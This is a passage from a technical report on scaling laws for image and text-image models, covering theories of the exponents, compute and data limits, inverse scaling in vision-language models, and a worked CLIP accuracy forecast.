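| Raw pixels, 32 by 32 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 256 codes, from 64 by 64 pixels | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 1,024 codes, from 64 by 64 pixels | 0.12 | 0.14 |

Raising the resolution from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 pixels roughly halved the exponent, while quadrupling the number of codes per picture barely changed it. All five fits include a floor, so small differences between their exponents mean little.

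The tokenizer does affect how quickly the quality of generated pictures improves with compute. In *When Worse is Better* (2024), generators using about 1,000 codes beat those using about 131,000 at low compute, and the order reversed at high compute. Similarly, generators with 576 tokens per picture did worse than those with 256 or 400 at low compute but better at high compute. A developer who compared tokenizers only in small runs would pick the wrong one for a large run. These curves track the Fréchet distance (FID), not the loss, so they do not show how the loss exponent changes.

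A tokenizer can also change the constants of a scaling law without changing any exponent. For example, Yan and colleagues found that raw pixels scale as predictably as text but need 10 to 20 times as many tokens per parameter, because a single pixel carries so little meaning. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) studies how text compression affects scaling and predicts that compression will matter just as much for images, but leaves that experiment to future work.

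### Similarities and differences

In both kinds of data, average performance improves smoothly over several orders of magnitude of compute, and each tenfold increase brings a smaller absolute gain than the last. The constants depend on the training data in both cases.

The clearest difference is that text-to-image models get close to their floor, the level below which loss cannot fall, with far less compute. At 1 petaflop-day, about 7% of the 2020 text-to-image models' loss was still reducible. By the corrected formula for language, about 8% of Chinchilla's loss was still reducible after several thousand times as much compute. Models of small images approach the floor early partly because so much of their loss comes from fine detail that no model could predict.

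CLIP also differs from language models in that its scaling exponent depends on the task, ranging from 0.08 to 0.19 in the LAION-trained models of Cherti and colleagues. Exponents for language models might vary as much if researchers fitted them to individual tasks instead of an average loss, which obscures differences between tasks. The contrast may therefore be due more to how performance is measured than to contrastive training.

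### Explanations for the exponents

The main theory links an exponent to the number of independent ways the data vary. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but far fewer factors, such as pose and lighting, account for most of the variation. The possible pictures then form a surface, or manifold, with many fewer dimensions than pixels. Sharma and Kaplan propose that a network with N parameters divides this surface into about N pieces and fits a simple function to each one.

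If the surface has d dimensions and each piece has width s, then N is about s^(−d). A straight-line fit within a piece is wrong by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴. Substituting for s gives

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d), so α ≈ 4/d

With eight dimensions, halving the width of the pieces takes 256 times the parameters and cuts the reducible loss to a sixteenth, which gives an exponent of 0.5. With more dimensions, the same improvement takes many more parameters. In the theory, 4/d is the minimum exponent, where d is the number of dimensions, because the loss can fall faster with added parameters if the data have a simple structure.

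Sharma and Kaplan tested this by estimating d from the distances between neighbouring vectors in a network's last hidden layer. The prediction fitted well for networks learning artificial functions with 2 to 19 inputs, and for small CIFAR-10 classifiers. For GPT-2, an exponent of 0.076 implies 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90. That result satisfies the inequality but doesn't confirm the formula, and their method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions. They measured only about 7 dimensions for tokens from a single passage, so one number may not describe the structure of text.

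The exponent of 0.076 also comes from a fit without a floor, whereas the theory concerns the reducible loss. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses a similar rule, d = 2/α, which gives about 5.7 dimensions for Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent and about 26 for an exponent of 0.076. The paper attributes the difference to undertrained models in the study that reported 0.076, but the missing floor must account for part of it, so a dimension calculated from a published exponent depends on how the loss was fitted.

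For images, the exponents that Henighan and colleagues measured are at least in the expected order. Under the 4/d rule, their exponents for model size give about 17 dimensions at 8 by 8 pixels, 18 at 16 by 16 and 31 at 32 by 32, and larger pictures should vary in more ways. This does not test the theory, because the comparison includes no separate measurement of the dimension.

In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) extended the argument from model size to the amount of data. The formula again worked for artificial functions, but the relation was "less clear" for standard image datasets. When they merged the hundred categories of CIFAR-100 into broader ones, the exponent did not change, but adding noise to CIFAR-10 pictures changed it considerably. The rate therefore seems to depend more on the pictures than on the labels. This agrees with the evidence that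 training data affect CLIP's exponents, but a single dimension for the training data would not explain why the same CLIP models improve at different rates on different tasks.

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer theory that does not use manifolds. It uses two properties of the text to predict how fast language models improve with more data. The first is how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them, and the second is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. The formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched results for GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on two text datasets.

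Henighan and colleagues found that the loss on text falls steadily with position in the sequence, following a power law with a floor. This power law may not carry over to pictures in its present form. When pictures are read row by row, the loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre, so a longer context does not have the same regular effect.

None of these works tests its explanation on image-text pairs, but Sharma and Kaplan make one relevant prediction. If a loss is the sum of separate parts, the part with the most dimensions should set the exponent. They confirmed this by combining artificial problems with three and six inputs. By the same reasoning, the slower-improving part of a combined loss on pictures and captions would eventually determine the overall rate.

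## What the fits can forecast about multimodal capabilities

Forecasting what multimodal models will be able to do means estimating future compute and data, predicting a loss from them, predicting a benchmark score from that loss, and judging whether the score reflects a useful ability. Scaling laws work best for predicting the loss. The published laws for text-image models also come from training runs far smaller than the ones people want to forecast.

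### The size of the extrapolation

Most of the largest public fits for text-image models end between about 10²¹ and 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, though the 2022 CLIP fit includes one run of about 4 × 10²². The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for the language model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. That is 100,000 to 500,000 times the compute at which most of these fits end, and about 12,500 times the largest run in the 2022 study. The successful tests of text-image scaling laws have extrapolated by a factor of about five or less.

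Some leading models are smaller than Grok 4. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The largest may have used more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos. Even 10²⁶ FLOPs is 20,000 to 100,000 times the compute that most fits reach.

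### Future compute

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Three more years at that rate would multiply compute by 125, or by 64 to 216 across the interval.

Growth in training compute could also slow. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months, the longest that makes economic sense, around 2027. If they then stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. The leading labs have also been increasing their compute faster than the world's supply of chips has grown, which Epoch AI points out gets harder as their share of the supply rises. The computing power of chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, training compute would grow 16-fold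 in three years instead of 125-fold.

This eightfold disagreement has a fairly small effect on the loss because scaling exponents are small. With an exponent of 0.15, it changes the predicted reducible loss by a factor of 1.37.

### When unique image-text pairs run short

Data may be a tighter limit for contrastive models. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* estimates that the best use of about 6.4 × 10²¹ training FLOPs is to train a small CLIP model on 23 billion samples, with a 95% interval of 19 to 28 billion. MaMMUT needs about 12 billion. Comparing the study's estimates for two compute budgets implies that the best number of samples for CLIP grows as roughly C^0.72. If that trend continues, supplies of different sizes would last until these budgets:

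| Available pairs | Passes through them | Training compute at which CLIP needs them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion (the largest of the study's open datasets) | 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
| 1.4 billion | 10 | 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs |
| 100 billion (the largest reported collection) | 1 | 5 × 10²² FLOPs |
| 100 billion | 10 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |

Allowing ten passes is reasonable because Wang and colleagues found that, on standard benchmarks, ten passes through 10 billion pairs worked about as well as one pass through 100 billion. Even with ten passes, a CLIP model would exhaust the largest reported collection using about 1/400 of the compute used to train Grok 4. Enough compute to exhaust the known collections already exists, so the dates in any forecast of compute growth hardly matter here.

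The exponent of 0.72 is uncertain, however, because it comes from two points on one fitted line. The web also has images that these collections don't include, and models trained on text, mixed documents and video don't depend only on captioned images.

Evidence from language models suggests that repetition is a worse substitute for new data in larger models. Qin and colleagues found that R*, the limit on what repetition can add to a dataset, depends on model size and tokens per parameter:

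R* = K × (D/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41)

Here K is a fitted constant. With 20 tokens per parameter, R* is about 4 for a model with 600 million parameters. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, R* falls to about 0.6, so unlimited repetition would be worth less than one additional dataset of the same size. The largest model in the fit had 600 million parameters, so the 0.6 figure is only a rough guide. CLIP models tolerate more passes over the same data than language models do.

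*Practical Scaling Laws* adds a separate penalty for overfitting, proportional to N^γ/D^δ, where D counts only unique examples. This penalty grows with model size and does not shrink with longer training. With a fixed dataset, the best achievable loss therefore gets worse beyond a certain model size.

### From compute to loss

The same study measured how well scaling laws predict the loss of runs that use more compute. It set aside roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute and fitted the standard two-variable formula to the rest. The typical prediction error was between 2% and 10% on five published sets of language-model runs, and about 17% for small image classifiers trained with repeated data on CIFAR-100.

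Only about 8% of Chinchilla's loss is still reducible, so a 2% error in the total loss would equal a quarter of what more scale could remove. These tests also covered short extrapolations, and a small error in an exponent causes larger errors in the predicted loss over longer ones. If the true exponent is 0.15 and the fit gives 0.17, the predicted reducible loss is about 5% too low after a tenfold increase in compute and 21% too low after a 100,000-fold increase.

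Forecasts based on past progress over time can also fail when developers change their methods. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal record of pretraining losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Someone who extended the first line by nine months would have predicted a drop of less than 0.02, while the second line gives 0.12.

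This break is consistent with the scaling laws, which relate loss to compute for a fixed training method. OpenAI's record mixes the effects of compute, data and better methods, and it covers code, not images. But it shows that a forecast can be badly wrong if it assumes methods will keep improving at their past rate.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Loss is a useful guide to how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it does not measure what developers add later, including through reinforcement learning, which trains a model to solve problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responding to Pachocki's proposal that labs use loss to set common limits on AI development. Kaplan led the 2020 study of language models and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

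oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures, with scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also have almost equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140.

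Reasoning at answer time adds to the gap because it may improve a model's answers while leaving its pretraining loss unchanged. On Epoch AI's capability index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. Epoch AI observes that progress sped up around the time labs began to focus on reinforcement learning, though the timing alone does not prove that this focus caused the speedup.

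When the training method stays fixed, scores often follow smooth curves. Nezhurina and colleagues found this for CLIP and MaMMUT on ImageNet, on the average of 35 classification tasks, on five sets of harder ImageNet-style pictures, and on labelling image pixels after further training. Their formula predicts error directly from compute, which avoids converting a loss into a score. These results are good evidence that average scores are predictable over modest increases in compute, but weaker evidence about individual skills, which an average can hide.

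### Skills on which larger models do worse

In *On the Limits of Scale* (October 2026), Saxena, Suglia and colleagues looked for inverse scaling, meaning tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. They tested 19 open vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and answer in text. The models came from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Gemma 3 and Molmo 2) and ranged from about 1 billion to 241 billion parameters. Each answered 29,386 questions from eight benchmarks, with its reasoning mode turned off.

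Within each family, the team compared every pair of models on every type of question and calculated

net = questions only the smaller model got right − questions only the larger model got right

They counted a comparison as inverse scaling if it had at least 20 questions and a net of at least 5. By this standard, they found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The rate was 14.4% on BLINK, a test of visual perception that often requires comparing several images, and about 1.5% on a test of understanding diagrams. Some of the gaps were large:

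| Type of question | Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw puzzles | Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 22.0 points |
| Jigsaw puzzles | Molmo 2, 4 billion | Molmo 2, 8 billion | 20.7 points |
| Comparing views of a scene | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 22.6 points |
| Basic economic principles | Gemma 3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion | 39.4 points |

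Chance probably accounts for many of the smaller cases. Only 133 of the 375 reached p < 0.05, even before correction for the thousands of comparisons, and the team selected the cases using the same data. The better evidence is that 13 types of question produced cases in at least three of the four families. Mixtures of experts don't explain all the cases either, since 193 remained when the team compared only dense models.

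Scale still helps overall. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, and the smallest model in a family beat the largest by five or more questions in only 9 of 666 comparisons. Performance on most of the affected skills rose and fell as models grew, rather than declining steadily. Uneven progress on individual skills is therefore more likely than permanent decline.

Saxena and colleagues suggest several possible causes: larger models may lose particular perceptual skills, choose plausible wrong options, or suffer from their mix of training data, and mixtures of experts may have problems of their own. The study cannot separate these causes, because models in one family can differ in image encoder, training data and later training as well as size.

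Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the median net from 8 to 0. But 96 of the 375 cases remained, and part of the improvement came from the smaller models getting worse. Some of the shrinkage was probably also due to chance, because the team had chosen the cases for their large gaps.

### Word order, counting and spatial relations

CLIP-type models have more persistent weaknesses, including spatial relations and counting, where extra compute helped the OpenCLIP models little or not at all. Larger vision-language models do not reliably count better, either. Saxena and colleagues note that Qwen3-VL's published CountBench scores fall from 88.4 with 2 billion parameters to 84.9 with 4 billion and 80.5 with 8 billion.

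The contrastive loss also does little to teach a model word order. Suppose a picture shows a dog chasing a cat. To choose the right caption from a batch of 32,768, the model mainly needs to detect the dog, the cat and perhaps the chase. The caption "a cat chasing a dog" will almost never be among the wrong answers, so ignoring word order barely raises the loss. More pairs of the same kind would not change this, although training on deliberately reversed captions could. A captioning loss, as in MaMMUT, does more to teach word order because the model has to predict the words in sequence. This argument is based on how the losses work and does not give a rate of improvement for either kind of model.

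### What the laws leave out

A scaling law describes one training method and one source of data, and changing either can matter as much as a large increase in compute. In Nezhurina and colleagues' list of L/14 models, CLIP scores 79.2% on ImageNet when trained on DataComp and 81.4% when trained for about as long on DFN, a dataset selected with a different filter. By their formula, gaining 2.2 points on DataComp would take about 3.4 times the compute. Part of the gain may be specific to ImageNet, because the model that filtered DFN had trained on it. Similarly, SigLIP 2 scores 82.4%, compared with 80.4% for the original SigLIP, after training on the same number of samples from the same collection.

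Nobody seems to have measured how much of the recent progress in multimodal models came from scale. For AI in general, *My picture of the present in AI* gives a rough guess that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress, and compute and data for the rest. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, which is consistent with that guess. Neither source separates out the effect of scale on image capabilities.

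Small experiments can also miss improvements that matter only at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixtures of experts save 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ FLOPs but make training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. MaMMUT is a real example, since it overtakes CLIP only in larger runs.

The leading labs know more than they publish. Anthropic's new chart includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and 机器之心 reports that the November model scores well above the company's strongest released model. Each lab measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the curves but not their levels. The curves are for text and code, so they give no direct evidence about images.

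### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer plans to train a CLIP model with 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, about 85 times the compute of the largest CLIP run in the 2025 comparison. In that study's units, which leave out the backward pass, this is 10¹⁴ GFLOPs. The formula for DataComp gives an ImageNet error of

57.862 × (10¹⁴)^(−0.227) + 0.111 = 0.038 + 0.111 = 0.149

or an accuracy of 85.1%. Most of the predicted error is now the floor, which the existing runs do not determine well. To see how much this matters, one can change the floor and adjust the other constants so that the curve still passes through the same values at 10¹⁰ and 10¹² GFLOPs:

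| Floor | Exponent | Accuracy at 10¹² GFLOPs | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 0.193 | 78.0% | 83.0% | 86.2% | 88.3% |
| 11.1% (published) | 0.227 | 78.0% | 82.4% | 85.1% | 86.6% |
| 14% | 0.273 | 78.0% | 81.7% | 83.7% | 84.8% |

Halfway between the two matching points, the alternative curves differ from the published one by less than half a point, about as much as two identical training runs can differ. At 10¹⁴ GFLOPs, they span 2.5 points. The study's 95% interval for a smaller CLIP run extends 0.8 points in each direction. Widening the span by that much at each end gives a forecast of roughly 83% to 87%. This sensitivity range has no formal probability attached, and the published intervals for smaller extrapolations have sometimes been too narrow.

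The forecast also assumes that new pairs are plentiful. If the trend in the best number of samples continues, this run would need about 370 billion samples, or some 260 passes through DataComp's 1.4 billion pairs. Wang and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how much this repetition would reduce accuracy. Their fitted ImageNet error floor was 3.4 points higher with 1 billion pairs than with 100 billion. Raising the floor here by the same amount lowers the central forecast to about 82% and the range to about 80% to 84%. That is slightly worse than the formula predicts for a tenth of the compute with fresh data. With 100 billion pairs, the run would need fewer than four passes, and repetition should reduce accuracy only a little.

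Changing the method could affect the result as much as a shortage of data could. The formula for MaMMUT predicts 88.0% at the same compute, although the MaMMUT L/14 model trained on 12.8 billion samples scored 1.7 points below its forecast.

Whether such a gain is useful depends on the task. An increase from 79.2%, the measured accuracy of the DataComp L/14 model, to 85.1% would mean 28% fewer mistakes in classifying ImageNet photographs. The formula gives no estimate for tasks that depend on counting objects or telling left from right.
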